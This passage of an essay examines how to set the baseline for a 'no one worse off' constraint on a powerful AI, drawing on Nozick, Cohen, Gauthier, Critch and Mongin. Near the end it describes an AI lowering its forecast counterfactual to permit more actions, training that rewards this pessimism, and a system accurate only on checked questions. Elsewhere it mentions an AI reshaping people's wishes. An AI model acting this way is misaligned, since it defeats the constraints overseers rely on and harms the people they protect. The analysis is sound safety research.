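The commenter admitted that the split wasn't especially fair, but it is the one the Nash formula gives if the baseline is the world without the extra cakes. If the heretics get $h$ cakes in total, the fanatic's net gain is $20 - 2h$, so he will block any plan that gives them more than 10. All ten people could have two cakes each if he didn't hate the heretics, but because he does, he gets at least half the cakes despite being a tenth of the group. If he minded each heretic's cake nineteen times as much as he enjoyed his own, the nine heretics could have at most one cake in total.

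One fanatic who is willing to trade can't make improvement impossible, but he can make it very lopsided. Two people who hate each other can make it impossible. Suppose Gregg and Jeff each gain 1 point for a cake of their own and lose 2 for each cake the other gets. Giving Gregg a cake costs Jeff 2 points, so Jeff needs two cakes to make up for it. Those cost Gregg 4 points, so he needs four in total, and so on. No number of cakes can make one of them better off without making the other worse off. If each lost only half a point for the other's cake, one cake apiece would leave both of them half a point better off. Even finite hatred can therefore cause a deadlock, if people mind each other's gains more than they value their own.

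The commenter thought that real people are mostly on the safe side of that line, because the fanatics and heretics of the world already trade with each other. This is good evidence about ordinary commerce but weaker evidence about Gregg's second objection, because buying bread from a heretic doesn't put an evil ruler in charge of the world. The commenter also suggested that the AI could make the cakes and then dismantle itself, so that no such ruler remained. Cederborg answered proposals of this sort by saying that even a brief intervention could decide the world's fate, and Gregg may care about how the world got there as well as how it ends up.

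Changing the baseline to a deployed AI that stays idle helps in one respect, because doing nothing then always passes and the permitted set is never empty. Gregg can no longer object merely that an AI exists and punishes nobody, since that is already true in the baseline. He might still object when it starts to act, if he is troubled by an evil AI using its power and not just having it. And if he minds heretics' gains as such, the new baseline doesn't help, because curing a heretic still leaves him worse off than an idle AI would. The new baseline also guarantees less to everybody who has come to depend on the system, like the patients whose hospital can no longer order its own drugs.

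### Leaving out wishes about other people

Cederborg's remedy, proposed in 2023, is a modified parliament in which a preference about Steve counts only if it is concern for Steve's well-being or if Steve would approve of the AI taking it into account. The same rule protects everyone. He presents it as necessary but not sufficient for a safe design.

In the lottery, the fanatic's wish to hurt others no longer affects what he would choose, so the threat of hell disappears. In the cake example, the fanatic's utility now depends only on how many cakes he gets, so two cakes each becomes a Pareto improvement and the Nash formula selects it. Gregg and Jeff also lose their vetoes over other people's lives.

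The rule assumes that an AI can tell which preferences are about whom. A person's choices reveal how they rank whole outcomes, and the ranking doesn't come divided into a part about their own life and a part about everyone else's. One could suppose that it is a sum,

$$u_i = v_i(\text{own life}) + w_i(\text{other people's lives})$$

and keep only $v_i$ and the kind or welcome parts of $w_i$. But many wishes fit neither term neatly. Gregg might say that he has no wishes about Steve at all and simply doesn't want to live under an evil ruler. To discount this, the AI has to trace the wish back to his belief that the ruler ought to punish Steve, and decide that the belief is what counts. Cederborg acknowledges that there will be many borderline cases, though he thinks any common-sense reading of the rule would remove the threat in his thought experiment.

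"Concern for well-being" is hard to define, because a fanatic may sincerely believe that torment will save Steve's soul and so want it for Steve's good. The AI can reject that preference only by relying on some view of what is good for Steve. If it uses Steve's own view, the first half of the rule adds little to the second. Otherwise the designers must supply one, and they are then choosing a theory of the good life, which a Pareto constraint was supposed to let them avoid.

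Leaving out hostile preferences also affects people whom few would call fanatics. If a woman wants her sister's murderer to go to prison, any wish to be safe from him still counts, because it is about her own life. Her belief that he deserves prison doesn't count, because it is about him and he won't approve of it. The same applies to someone who thinks that billionaires have too much power and should lose some of it. In Drexler's picture of an abundant future that preserves the ranking of rich and poor, a poor person's objection to the ranking would count only so far as it concerned their own life.

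Yudkowsky had considered a related filter because he worried that most people might turn out to be "selfish bastards" who would happily own artificial people as slaves. If those who contributed to building the AI found humanity's verdict too horrible, the AI would work it out again, leaving out the parts of people that would ignore everyone else's wishes if they had unchecked power. He saw some poetic justice in this, since people who believe in acting unilaterally can hardly complain when others unilaterally exclude them. His filter would probably remove many of the people Cederborg is worried about. But it lets a small group of contributors decide when to use it, whereas Cederborg's condition applies to everyone from the start.

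The case for Cederborg's condition is that it matches a widely held view about freedom, that how Steve lives is mainly Steve's business. Under a random dictator with no such limit, each person has an equal chance of deciding everything, including how everyone else lives and suffers, and it is hard to see why anybody should have even one chance in eight billion of deciding that. The drawback is that the rule stops taking each person's word about whether they are worse off. Gregg prefers a world without the AI and judges that it has made things worse for him. Under the modified rule, the AI may go ahead anyway, because the preference behind his objection doesn't count.

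## Rights and boundaries as the baseline

Cederborg's condition keeps other people's wishes from deciding how Steve lives, and a rights baseline also protects him from what they do. It begins with a list of things each person is entitled to keep, such as their body, a home and some savings. Each person's baseline is the position they would be in if everyone respected the list and nobody did them any favours. The list stays the same however strong the other parties are and whatever the AI becomes able to do.

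A designer could turn the list into either of two rules. A consent rule would forbid the AI to touch anything on the list unless the owner agrees. A floor would only require that each person end up at least as well off as if they had kept everything on the list. Suppose an AI takes a sleeping woman's kidney for a patient who needs one, and leaves her so much money that she afterwards prefers the result to her old situation. This breaks the consent rule but satisfies the floor. The Pareto constraint, $u_i(x) \ge d_i$, is a floor, so on its own it would allow the operation.

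### Who got to the land first

John Locke argued that people can come to own unowned land by working it, as long as they leave "enough and as good" for others. Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) loosens this condition, requiring only that nobody be worse off than if the land had stayed open to all. Losing free use of the land counts as a loss, but losing the chance to claim some of it or losing customers to the new owner does not. Someone whose claim would make others worse off may still take the land if he compensates them.

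Nozick saw that the rule depends on what people's situation is compared with. He asked, "no worse off than they would be how?", and said that fixing the baseline needed more investigation than he could give it. He still treated the baseline as very low. He thought life on unowned land was so poor, compared with what a society with private property produces, that only a catastrophe could put anyone below that level.

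Cohen's reply, discussed earlier with the fenced field, is that this comparison leaves out too many alternatives. *Self-Ownership, World-Ownership, and Equality* (Cohen 1986) gives a fuller example with two people. It uses letters for the harvests, and the numbers here are invented to fit them. A and B both live off open land, where A gets 10 bushels of wheat and B gets 8. Then A takes the land, organizes the work and hires B for a wage of 9 bushels, keeping 20. This satisfies Nozick's condition because B has gained a bushel. The table compares B's 9 bushels with what B would have had in other cases.

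| What might have happened instead | A | B | B's 9 bushels compared with this |
|---|---|---|---|
| The land stays open | 10 | 8 | 1 more |
| B takes it first and organizes as well as A | 11 | 18 | 9 fewer |
| B takes it first and organizes much better | 21 | 21 | 12 fewer |
| B takes it first and can't organize at all | 10 | 8 | 1 more |
| They own it jointly and must agree on any change | 15.5 | 13.5 | 4.5 fewer |

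The last row assumes that the land would stay open if either refused, and that they split the gain of 11 evenly. If the land is jointly owned from the start, A can't take it without B's permission, whatever A offers. Cohen compares this to a house that two people own together, where one can't wall off a third of it against the other's will, even if what remains is worth more than the other's original share. Nozick has to assume that the land belonged to nobody to let A go ahead, and Cohen complains that Nozick never argues for this.

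The same table applies to a powerful AI. The open land corresponds to the world without the AI, A to the first developer to build it, and B to a slightly slower rival or the public. The no-AI counterfactual uses only the first row.

Cohen adds two variations that also apply to AI. In one, B could have taken the land first but held back out of regard for A. A then gains by being more ruthless, just as a careless developer would gain from a rival's decision to delay a launch for safety. In the other, A can't organize anything, so after taking the land A tells B to plan the work for the same wage of 9. B now produces the whole increase, and A still keeps it. Translators are in much the same position if their published work was used to train a translation system and they now correct its output for slightly more than they could earn without it.

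The obvious fix is to require that nobody be worse off than under any reasonable alternative, but Cohen thought that almost certainly no economic system could pass this test. An example he used to make a different point shows why. Under one system Jack, Jill and Mary get 10, 8 and 6. Under the only other feasible system they get 10, 5 and 9. Mary can object to the first system because she would get 9 under the second, and Jill can object to the second because she would get 8 under the first. So if each person's baseline is their best alternative, neither system is permitted.

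Cohen concluded that we should give up this way of testing economic systems. One alternative he considered was Rawls's difference principle, which picks the system whose worst-off person does best. It selects the first system, where the worst-off person has 6 rather than 5. But it compares Mary's position with Jill's and lets Mary lose 3 for the sake of somebody else, which a Pareto constraint would forbid.

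### Removing what people gained by harming others

The philosopher David Gauthier wanted a starting point for bargaining that rewards neither strength nor past theft. He argued that "fair procedures yield an impartial outcome only from an impartial initial position" (quoted in Lehning, *Right Constraints?*). He therefore adapted Nozick's condition into a rule for all dealings between people who hope to cooperate, which says that nobody may better their own situation through interaction that worsens somebody else's (Gauthier 1986, *Morals by agreement*). Bargaining then starts from the situation people would be in if nobody had ever broken the rule.

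Gauthier tests whether I have worsened your situation by comparing it with what you could expect in my absence. A thief fails this test because he is better off than he would be without his victim, and the victim is worse off than without the thief. A fisherman who dumps waste in a river and kills the fish downstream passes, because he would dump the waste even if nobody lived there and so gains nothing from his neighbour's presence. Gauthier accepted this surprising result because he wanted to rule out taking advantage of people, which he distinguished from harming them.

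Buchanan let people bargain from whatever they would hold after fighting. *Liberties, Not Rights* (Torek 1994) sets out Gauthier's reply. Once people have stopped fighting, nobody gains by starting again, so the threat to resume fighting, which is supposed to sustain the agreement, isn't credible. People who keep making concessions to a former predator also encourage others to prey on people before bargaining with them.

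In the earlier example of a developer and the public, bargaining from fallbacks of 60 and −50 left the public at −5. Gauthier's rule removes the threatened damage from the starting point but keeps the developer's 60, as long as the developer didn't earn it at the public's expense. The developer then gets 80 and the public gets 20.

The main objection to Gauthier is that a party with better weapons has no obvious reason to start from a position that ignores those weapons. Gauthier answered that insisting on fair terms is rational, because people who will accept any deal that beats no deal invite exploitation. If everybody insisted, nobody could do better by settling for less. But according to Koons (1994), Jody Kraus and Jules Coleman pointed out that whether insisting is rational depends on what you expect others to do. If the public rejects −5 and holds out for 20, it gets 20 if the developer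 backs down and −50 otherwise. A developer that needs the public's cooperation might well back down, but one whose system can already run without that cooperation has much less reason to. So Gauthier's baseline, like a climate treaty, is easier to agree on while each side can still refuse the other.

The baseline "in my absence" can also be as unreliable as "without the AI". Hubin and Lambeth (1988), in *Providing for Rights*, imagine a region with two slave owners, one cruel and the other even crueller. If the less cruel owner disappeared, the other would own all the slaves. By Gauthier's test, the less cruel owner therefore hasn't worsened anyone's situation, although he is the kind of parasite the test was meant to catch. A developer who defends a harmful system by pointing to a more careless rival uses the same excuse. Hubin and Lambeth also object that the rule allows people to harm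 others to avoid a loss of their own, even when the harm is out of proportion to the loss. It would let a company ruin a town if that were the only way to avoid a small repair bill.

Gauthier also hoped to derive property from his rule, but Torek argues that it gives much less than full ownership. Suppose you farm land that I would have farmed if you weren't there, so I have to use poorer land and get 6 bushels instead of 10. If I take 4 of your bushels without paying, I make you worse off, but I am no better off than I would have been without you, so the rule doesn't forbid it.

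The translator gets 5 if a developer deploys its system and 8 if nobody builds one. By Gauthier's test, the developer may deploy, since the translator's loss is incidental to the developer's profits. By Torek's reading of the same test, the translator may then take 3 of those profits without asking. Most developers who like the first conclusion would want a stronger theory of property before accepting the second.

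### A place to walk away to

Critch arrived at boundaries through bargaining theory rather than a theory of property. He starts by noting that game theory alone predicts very little, because a huge range of outcomes can be stable when people can talk, make commitments and meet repeatedly. Bargaining theory picks one outcome from that range, but only given a disagreement point.

Critch next argues that a disagreement point has to stay constant. In practice, what you get if talks fail depends on what happens during them. If your business partner makes an unacceptable threat, you may call the police instead of going home, which changes the partner's fallback. Nash dealt with this by letting the parties choose their threats. Critch's answer is that both parties need a protected place to go back to, which for many people is their home. Norms such as "mind your own business" simplify negotiations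 by giving each person the option of going home and getting on with something else.

By a boundary, he means a layer that physically or cognitively separates a living system from its surroundings, and that isn't just a matter of the system's own opinion. His examples include a cell membrane, a person's skin, a fence around a yard, a computer network's firewall and a national border. To find out which boundaries protect a fallback, he asks whether there is already one that is physically strong. If there isn't, he asks whether a social convention protects it. If that fails too, he asks whether the parties would have agreed to respect each other's boundaries behind a veil of ignorance, meaning before they knew who they would be. People who would have agreed can perhaps treat the agreement as made, even though they never spoke. (Cederborg has replied that no such agreement is possible among people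 who include Gregg and Jeff.)

Walls, locks and firewalls only stop people who can't get through them. If the fallback depends on physical strength, a party whose AI can open any lock has a secure home and nobody else does, so the fallback is the threat point again. Protection would then have to come from convention or from the imagined agreement, so the AI's designers would have to build it in deliberately.

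Vladimir Nesov, commenting under Critch's post, suggested that boundaries give a series of fallbacks, each less comfortable than the last. If a bargain fails and one side crosses a boundary, the parties can bargain again from a tighter boundary, and so on. Each level still has a definite floor. For example, two countries might first bargain with their borders intact, then, after an invasion, over which cities the army will stay out of, and later over whether it will spare the civilians in its path.

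A Pareto constraint that uses boundaries as its baseline needs a rule for choosing which boundary to use. If the AI always uses the most recent boundary that still holds, an invader lowers its victim's baseline by invading, and the AI may then enforce a settlement that leaves the victim with only the cities it still holds. If the AI uses the original border, returning the territory leaves the invader no worse off than the baseline, however much the invader would now like to keep it. Using the original border is better for the victim, but it requires the AI to decide which border was the original one, which is difficult because most borders are older than anyone alive and many were created by invasion.

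### Finding a boundary with mathematics

Critch thought the idea was missing from utility theory. Jan Kulveit, another commenter, pointed out that biologists had studied living things as self-maintaining systems for decades, and that the neuroscientist Karl Friston and his colleagues had written many papers on the boundaries of such systems. Critch agreed, but said this work hadn't made its way into economics or game theory.

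The tool that he took up in a later part of his sequence, *Defining boundaries as directed Markov blankets*, comes from the study of probability. A set of variables $B$ is a Markov blanket between an inside $X$ and an outside $Y$ if, once you know $B$, learning about one side tells you nothing more about the other:

$$p(X, Y \mid B) = p(X \mid B)\,p(Y \mid B)$$

For a person, $B$ might be the state of their skin and senses. If you knew that state exactly, learning the weather would give you no further information about the inside of the body, because the weather affects it only through the skin and senses. A directed version distinguishes the parts through which influence comes in, such as eyes and ears, from the parts through which it goes out, such as hands and speech. Some influence bypasses any real boundary, so the separation is a matter of degree.

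This method is attractive because it finds boundaries without relying on anybody's opinion about who owns what, but it doesn't yet provide a baseline. The equation doesn't distinguish a surgeon whom the patient has hired from an attacker with a knife, since both cut through the skin. A pebble also has a surface that separates its inside from its outside, so something else has to explain why the pebble has no rights. And a Pareto constraint needs a level of welfare $d_i$ for each person, which a statement about probabilities doesn't provide. The designer still has to describe the life a person would lead with the boundary intact, including how much food and money are inside it.

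Another difficulty is that every useful boundary has openings, as the commenter romeostevensit observed. Cells take in food, houses have doors, and people learn by listening. A rule against any uninvited influence would forbid driving a car, because the exhaust reaches strangers' lungs, and practically every launch of a new technology that might kill a bystander. The designer therefore has to set a level of risk below which crossing a boundary doesn't count as a violation. A strict limit would forbid the kind of launch that Bostrom's arithmetic favours, however many years of life the survivors gained.

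### What an AI could do from outside

Almost anyone would agree that killing people, seizing their land or breaking into their homes crosses a boundary. Critch thinks human extinction from AI is largely a question of whether such boundaries hold. In these cases, the baseline gives a clear answer without requiring a forecast of a world without AI. Other things a powerful AI could do are much harder to classify.

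Persuasion can harm someone without clearly violating a boundary. If an AI talks a man into giving it his savings, it has only spoken to him, and he has handed over the money himself. Critch counts the mind as having a boundary, but a designer would still have to specify which words violate it. A welfare test doesn't solve the problem, because people's wishes can be manipulated too. Hubin and Lambeth describe a father who stunts his children's development and trains them to want only to serve him. Their wishes are satisfied, so by their own judgment they are no worse off than they would be without him, and he doesn't violate Gauthier's rule. An AI that could reshape people's wishes could satisfy a Pareto constraint in the same way.

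The line could be drawn at influence that would stop working if the person understood how it worked. This would rule out the father's influence and allow an honest argument. It is less clear how this applies to a sad song at a charity dinner, which may still work on people who know why the organizers chose it. It also doesn't settle what the AI should do when its honest arguments are so good that almost everybody ends up agreeing with it.

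Surveillance often doesn't have to cross a firewall. An AI might infer from a woman's purchases that she is pregnant, using records the shop was entitled to keep, without anyone entering her home or opening her letters. Even a break-in may not affect her welfare if she never finds out. Hubin and Lambeth describe a doctor who drugs people at night and makes them work in his laboratory, but the drug leaves them fully rested. If harm means a worse experience of life, he hasn't harmed them. On Gauthier's behalf, they reply that people presumably don't want to be used like this, so the doctor has gone against their wishes. But if going against someone's wishes is enough to harm them, a woman who takes up bodybuilding harms a former boyfriend who can't bear the thought of it.

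A list of rights settles both cases without measuring welfare. The sleepers own their bodies and the girlfriend owns hers, so the doctor is in the wrong and she isn't. For the same reason, Gregg couldn't veto a cure for heretics on the grounds that it makes him worse off, as long as his own body and home are untouched and the list is a consent rule. His objection would count again if the designer went back to a floor measured by each person's own utility.

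Market disruption crosses none of the boundaries on the list. Nozick says that a newcomer who competes with a seller hasn't worsened the seller's situation in the sense he means, so the translator has no claim to her old customers. He sets a limit where people's lives depend on one owner. Someone who holds the only water hole in a desert may not charge whatever he likes, even if he became the only owner because all the others dried up. Nor may anyone buy up all the drinkable water bit by bit. If companies running AI systems bid up the price of land and electricity until ordinary people couldn't afford to eat, each purchase might be legitimate alone, but by Nozick's reasoning the purchases together could break this limit. But the limit only protects people from falling below his low baseline, which is about what they could have got from unowned land.

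This baseline also gives little protection to services that people have come to rely on. If an AI stops ordering drugs for a hospital, it hasn't entered anybody's home or body. The patients have a complaint only if the list of rights includes promises and somebody promised them that the system would keep running. A self-driving car is different because it can injure its passenger if it stops steering. An AI can therefore easily stay outside other people's boundaries by doing nothing, unless it has already put people in danger.

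### The cure behind the fence

Nozick's example of withholding help is a medical researcher who makes a new drug from common chemicals and refuses to sell it except on his terms. He leaves others no worse off, since they can still buy the chemicals and wouldn't have had the drug without him. An AI company that kept a cure to itself would likewise leave others no worse off.

He allowed one potentially important exception. Other people might have invented the same thing later, so he suggested limiting patents to roughly the time an independent discovery would have taken. If leading AI developers are only a few months apart, a company would by that argument get a few months of exclusive rights over many of the things its system discovers. But this limits only the company's right to stop others, so nobody could make it hand over a formula it had kept secret.

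This baseline rests on the judgment that people may be forced not to harm others but never to help them. Cohen (1985), in *Nozick on Appropriation*, rejects this libertarian view but takes its appeal seriously. He asked fellow socialists to imagine that eye transplants were easy and that the state held a lottery whose losers had to give one eye to a blind person. Many who had denied that people own themselves became less sure. Duties not to interfere also have a practical advantage, because everyone can fulfil all of them at once by staying at home, while duties to help can require more than anyone has.

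The lottery supports rights over one's own body much better than rights over external property. Cohen pointed out that people have no tie to any part of the external world comparable to the tie they have to their bodies. *You Own Yourself and Nothing Else* goes further and concludes that nobody has ever come to own any natural resources. It uses a version of Locke's condition in which others must be no worse off than if the owner didn't exist. On that view, the researcher owns his body but has a much weaker claim to the land under the laboratory, and a company has a similarly weak claim to the ground and minerals that its data centres use.

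Critch's last question also has an awkward answer for anyone who wants boundaries without a duty to aid. Suppose you choose rules before you know whether you will own a cure or need it. If the owner loses 1 unit of welfare by sharing it and the patient gains 50, you would choose a duty to share even if you thought you were forty times as likely to be the owner. A designer who uses this veil of ignorance to justify boundaries, such as those protecting your home from a stronger neighbour, has to explain why the same reasoning doesn't also require sharing the cure.

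National borders raise the question of whose boundaries the AI should respect. A border protects a country from its neighbours, but it also keeps out anyone who might help the people in its prisons. If the list of protected boundaries includes those of governments, an AI that could free a political prisoner must leave him in prison. If it includes only those of individuals, the prisoner's boundary has already been broken, and the AI might be allowed, or even required, to cross the border to restore it. Locke, Nozick and Critch would draw up different lists, so the designer's choice of list affects whether the AI can free the prisoner.

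## Who works out the baseline, and what if people disagree about it

A designer can record where everybody stands today, but every other baseline has to be estimated. That means forecasting the world without the AI, the outcome of a fight, what each of eight billion people would choose as dictator, or the lives people would lead if everyone respected their rights. People who agree on which baseline to use can still disagree about what it would have given them. Whoever makes the estimate may also benefit from getting it wrong.

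### Agreeing for opposite reasons

In an invented example, an AI could take an action that leaves two people, A and B (not the A and B of the earlier three-person example), at 2 each. Without the action, the world follows one of two paths. On path P, A ends up at 8 and B at 0. On path Q, A ends up at 0 and B at 8.

A is 90% sure of Q, so A expects 0.1 × 8 = 0.8 without the action. B is 90% sure of P and also expects 0.8. Both accept the action, because 2 is more than 0.8.

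They can't both be right. If $p$ is the probability of path P, A should accept only if $8p \le 2$, which means $p$ is at most 1/4. B should accept only if $8(1-p) \le 2$, which means $p$ is at least 3/4. Whichever path the world would have followed, one of them gets 2 instead of 8. A Pareto constraint that relies on each person's own beliefs permits the action anyway, and the AI could truthfully report that everybody expected to gain.

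The philosopher and economist Philippe Mongin called this kind of agreement spurious unanimity. *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle* (Mongin 2015, written in 1997) gives the example of a proposed bridge between a poor, traditional country and a rich, fast-growing neighbour. Some people in the poor country want the bridge because they expect the foreign goods and techniques it brings in to end a backward way of life. The others want it because they expect it to add a little convenience and leave a valuable way of life alone. Everybody is in favour, but Mongin thought an international organization shouldn't treat this as a reason to pay for the bridge.

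Mongin argues that a preference isn't a reason by itself. An outsider who defers to people's agreement is relying on the reasons behind it, and here those reasons contradict each other. The agreement therefore counts neither for nor against the bridge, and the outsider has to decide some other way. Mongin assumed that everyone involved was rational, so better education or clearer thinking wouldn't remove the problem.

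He also showed that such cases are common in theory. If two people's probabilities differ at all, and they rank at least one pair of outcomes in opposite orders, the standard theory of choice under uncertainty allows infinitely many of them. An AI that searches a huge number of plans for one that everybody will accept will therefore find some that pass only because people's forecasts contradict each other, even if nobody intends this.

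An AI with its own forecast can't always respect unanimous preferences. If the AI thinks P and Q are equally likely, it expects A and B to get 4 each without the action, so it would refuse an action that they both want. Mongin discusses a theorem about this conflict. If a planner has a single set of probabilities and values, as a rational individual does, and always follows unanimous preferences, then under some technical conditions the planner's probabilities or values must match one person's.

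### Telling bets from bargains

Mongin first suggested respecting unanimity only when people agree on both the probabilities and the values behind it. Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler's *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance* (2014) proposes a rule that excludes fewer agreements. It starts from two trades with the same mathematics. In one, a person who prefers apples swaps fruit with a person who prefers bananas. In the other, Ann and Bill each bet a dollar on whether oil will cost more than $100 a barrel in a year. Ann thinks the chance is 2/3 and Bill thinks it is 1/3, so each expects to end up with about $1.33.

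Ann or Bill must be mistaken about oil, whereas nobody can be mistaken about preferring apples. But people with different beliefs can also make deals that aren't bets. Agnes has an idea for a company that would make $10 million if it succeeded and lose $1 million if it failed. She thinks it has a 90% chance of success but won't risk her own money. Barry thinks the chance is 30%, and he puts up the million in return for half the profit. Barry gains on average at any probability of success above 1/6, and Agnes gains at any probability above zero, so both would still want the deal if they agreed on either 30% or 90%.

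Gilboa and colleagues therefore count a change as an improvement only if it meets two conditions. Everyone it affects must prefer it, given their own beliefs. There must also be at least one set of probabilities that, if everybody shared it, would still lead all of them to prefer the change. Adapted to a Pareto constraint, the second condition requires some $p$ for which

$$\sum_s p(s)\,u_i(x,s) \ge \sum_s p(s)\,d_i(s) \quad \text{for every person } i$$

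Here $s$ is a possible future, $u_i(x,s)$ is person $i$'s welfare in that future if the AI takes action $x$, and $d_i(s)$ is their baseline in that future.

The table applies this to A and B, varying how much the action gives each of them. It also includes a stricter test, which Gilboa and colleagues credit to Gayer, that requires everyone to gain according to every person's beliefs.

| The action gives each | Each person's own beliefs | Some shared belief | Everybody's beliefs |
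|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | passes | fails | fails |
| 5 | passes | passes | fails |
| 7.5 | passes | passes | passes |

The shared-belief test permits any action that gives each of them at least 4, which is what both would expect if the paths were equally likely. The strictest test requires 7.2, because by B's forecast A would have had 7.2 without the action.

The strictest test is easy to abuse because anyone who claims to be certain that the world without AI would have been wonderful for everybody raises everybody's baseline and can block nearly any plan. Checking for a shared belief is harder to manipulate because it doesn't use anybody's actual beliefs, only a list of possible futures and people's utilities in each.

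The weak point is the list of possible paths. Suppose we add path R, on which A and B both get 0 without the action. If both gave R at least a 50% chance and split the rest equally between P and Q, they would both accept 2. The action now passes, although neither of them believes in R. Gilboa and colleagues discuss this problem using a similar case, in which two investors are each certain of a different future and the project pays off for both only in a third. A rival rule by Markus Brunnermeier, Alp Simsek and Wei Xiong avoids the problem by considering only mixtures of the beliefs that people actually hold. Gilboa and colleagues reply that once we know somebody is wrong, we can't rule out that everybody is. That is a fair reply for an analyst with no stake in the result, but an AI that writes its own list could make almost any action pass by adding a path that is terrible enough without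 the action.

The rule also doesn't undo bets that people have already made. If the AI has taken the action, A and B would both object to reversing it, because each still expects only 0.8 from the alternative.

Gilboa and colleagues can imagine someone defending people who knowingly trade on their own beliefs by saying that adults may bet if they like, but they can't imagine the same defense of a pension fund that bets with its members' money. An AI that acts for everyone alive is more like the pension fund, since most people would never see its plan or the forecasts that made the plan acceptable.

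Few people have exact probabilities for a world without AI. Gilboa and Samuelson, in *No-betting Pareto under ambiguity*, argue that the shared-belief rule may be too narrow for people who don't reason with a single set of probabilities. *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?* (2025) gives an impossibility result for planners who combine such people's preferences.

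### Asking people what they expect

An AI could estimate the baseline by asking people for their forecasts. Mongin's example shows why this can go badly wrong even when everyone gives the same answer. Suppose an urn holds nine black balls for every white one. Two people each draw a ball, look at it in private and put it back. An outsider then asks each of them how likely it is that they drew an even number of white balls between them, counting zero as even.

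Someone who drew a black ball answers 90%, because the other person probably drew black too. Someone who drew a white ball answers 10%, because the number is even only if the other person also drew white. If both answer 10%, both must have drawn white, so the right answer is 100%, but averaging their answers gives 10%.

The problem disappears if the two hear each other's answers, because each can then work out what the other saw. Mongin conjectures that harder cases would need more rounds of sharing answers. An AI that asks people how their lives would go without it should therefore let them compare forecasts before it records any, particularly if some of them know things that others don't, such as how far a rival developer has got.

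### Giving more influence to whoever predicts better

People may still disagree after they learn each other's beliefs. *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (Critch, 2017) asks how a machine should serve two owners in this position. The obvious method is to give each owner's utility a fixed weight and maximize the sum. Critch proved that this can leave both owners worse off, by their own forecasts, than another policy would.

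In his example, a robot will divide a cake between Alice and Bob. Each values a whole cake at 30, half at 20 and none at 0. Alice is 90% sure that the cake will look red to the robot, and Bob is 90% sure that it will look green. The robot could cut the cake in half, which would give each of them a value of 20. It could instead promise the whole cake to Alice if the cake looks red and to Bob if it looks green, and then each would expect 0.9 × 30 = 27.

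Critch's theorem describes every policy that the owners couldn't improve on for one of them without a loss to the other. The machine uses each owner's own beliefs to judge what is good for that owner, and it multiplies the owner's starting weight $w_j$ by the probability that the owner gave to what the machine has since observed:

$$w_j \times P_j(\text{observations})$$

If Alice and Bob start with equal weights and the cake looks red, Alice's weight becomes nine times Bob's. Giving her the whole cake scores 0.9 × 30 = 27 and cutting it in half scores 20, so she gets all of it. Influence moves towards whoever predicts better because both owners wanted to bet on their own forecasts. After three such observations, Alice's weight would be 729 times Bob's.

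By the rule of Gilboa and colleagues, the promise isn't an improvement on cutting the cake in half, because no single chance of red makes it better for both people. Alice gains only if the chance is above 2/3, and Bob gains only if it is below 1/3. So an AI that makes the most of its owners' disagreements will do so partly through bets that an outsider has good reason not to count as gains.

The result also depends on when the AI applies the baseline. Suppose the baseline is half a cake each. Before the robot looks at the cake, the promise passes, because both expect 27. If the robot tests the baseline again after seeing that the cake is green, it can't give Bob the whole cake, because Alice would get nothing. Alice and Bob therefore couldn't make the bet. *Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017), a later version of the work, notes a similar condition for contracts. Contracts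 that settle bets may attract more support, provided the parties still uphold them once they know who lost.

The difficulty is worse for a baseline because nobody ever sees the world that the AI replaced, whereas the robot can look at the cake. If A and B disagree only about whether path P or Q would have followed, nothing the AI observes after acting favours either of them. Neither gains influence, and each can go on believing that the action rescued them. If they also disagree about things the AI can check, influence shifts to the better predictor, which I find troubling for a different reason. Someone who has had little schooling or has believed a government's propaganda would predict badly, and would lose their say over their own life as well as over forecasts.

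Critch points out that the theorem also leaves out the baseline, meaning what each owner would have without a deal. He adds that an AI can satisfy the theorem while ignoring one owner completely. He lists the missing baseline as an unsolved problem, along with the risk that Alice overstates her fallback to get better terms.

### When the AI makes the forecast

If a powerful AI estimates the baseline itself, it can permit itself more actions by forecasting a worse counterfactual, because more actions count as improvements over a lower baseline. Its designers will still be tempted to let it make the estimate, since a very capable system may forecast better than any of the people it serves.

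The translator from earlier would be at 8 if nobody built a powerful AI and at 5 if the developer deployed one. If the system forecasts that she would be at 5 without it, perhaps because it predicts that other technology would take her customers anyway, the calculation leaves out her loss of 3. This can happen without deception. Suppose a developer trains a system with rewards for completed tasks, and the constraint blocks tasks that leave anyone below the forecast baseline. When a forecast is too pessimistic, the constraint blocks fewer tasks and the system gets more reward. Training then reinforces the pessimism, unless something else in the training penalizes it.

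People make the same mistake without any such incentive. In *On the Choice of Baselines in Multiattribute Portfolio Analysis*, Clemen and Smith warn that analysts scoring possible projects often assume, without noticing, that not doing a project earns the worst score on every criterion. A hospital that gives its old boiler a zero for safety, though the boiler works well, will greatly overrate a new one.

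People can eventually check an ordinary forecast against what happens, but once the AI has acted, they can't check a forecast of the world without it. Wainwright and Eckersley could grade their agents by rerunning the same simulated world without the agent, but nobody can rerun the real world.

The people affected have the opposite incentive, to overstate the baseline, because a higher one gives them more protection and usually a larger share. So if the AI's forecast is too low and everyone else's claims are too high, choosing the midpoint rewards whoever exaggerates most.

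A third party could set the estimate instead. The closest model is a procedure that Gilboa and colleagues imagine for large financial deals. The parties would show a regulator the possible futures, what each party holds, and a single forecast under which nobody loses. The regulator would specify the allowed utility functions in advance so that the parties couldn't pick convenient ones. Gilboa and colleagues admit that finance chiefs computing integrals before a judge may sound outlandish, but they compare it to the analysis that firms already present when seeking approval for a merger.

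For an AI, the regulator would have to write the list of futures as well, because of the trouble with path R. It could fix the forecast before deployment and bar the system from revising it, but the forecast would then go out of date, like the projected snapshot under which the AI was to blame for the translator's illness. If the regulator instead revised the forecast every year, the system would have a year to influence the evidence, and possibly the regulator.

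Some counterfactuals are at least partly observable. A government could choose a hundred towns by lottery to receive a system a year late, and compare them with the towns that get it first. It could also ask the system beforehand how the late towns will fare, and check the answer. This would work for a system like a hospital scheduler, whose effects mostly stay in one town. It would work much less well for a system that changes wages and prices everywhere, because the late towns would no longer show what life is like without it. And if a system can recognize which questions will be checked, it might be accurate only on those.

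### Satisfying every baseline at once

Even with perfect estimates, people could still disagree about which baseline is right. An AI could refuse to act unless everyone ends up at or above every candidate baseline, but none of the four options in the three-person example meets that test.

The same failure can occur with other numbers. The test would require 8 each for A and B, since A would have had 8 on one path and B would have had 8 on the other. If their welfare depends on the same resources, no path supplied enough for both to have 8. Each person is entitled to do as well as in the world that is best for them, and those worlds usually differ. Anyone can also shrink the permitted set by adding a candidate baseline, so somebody has to decide which candidates are reasonable.

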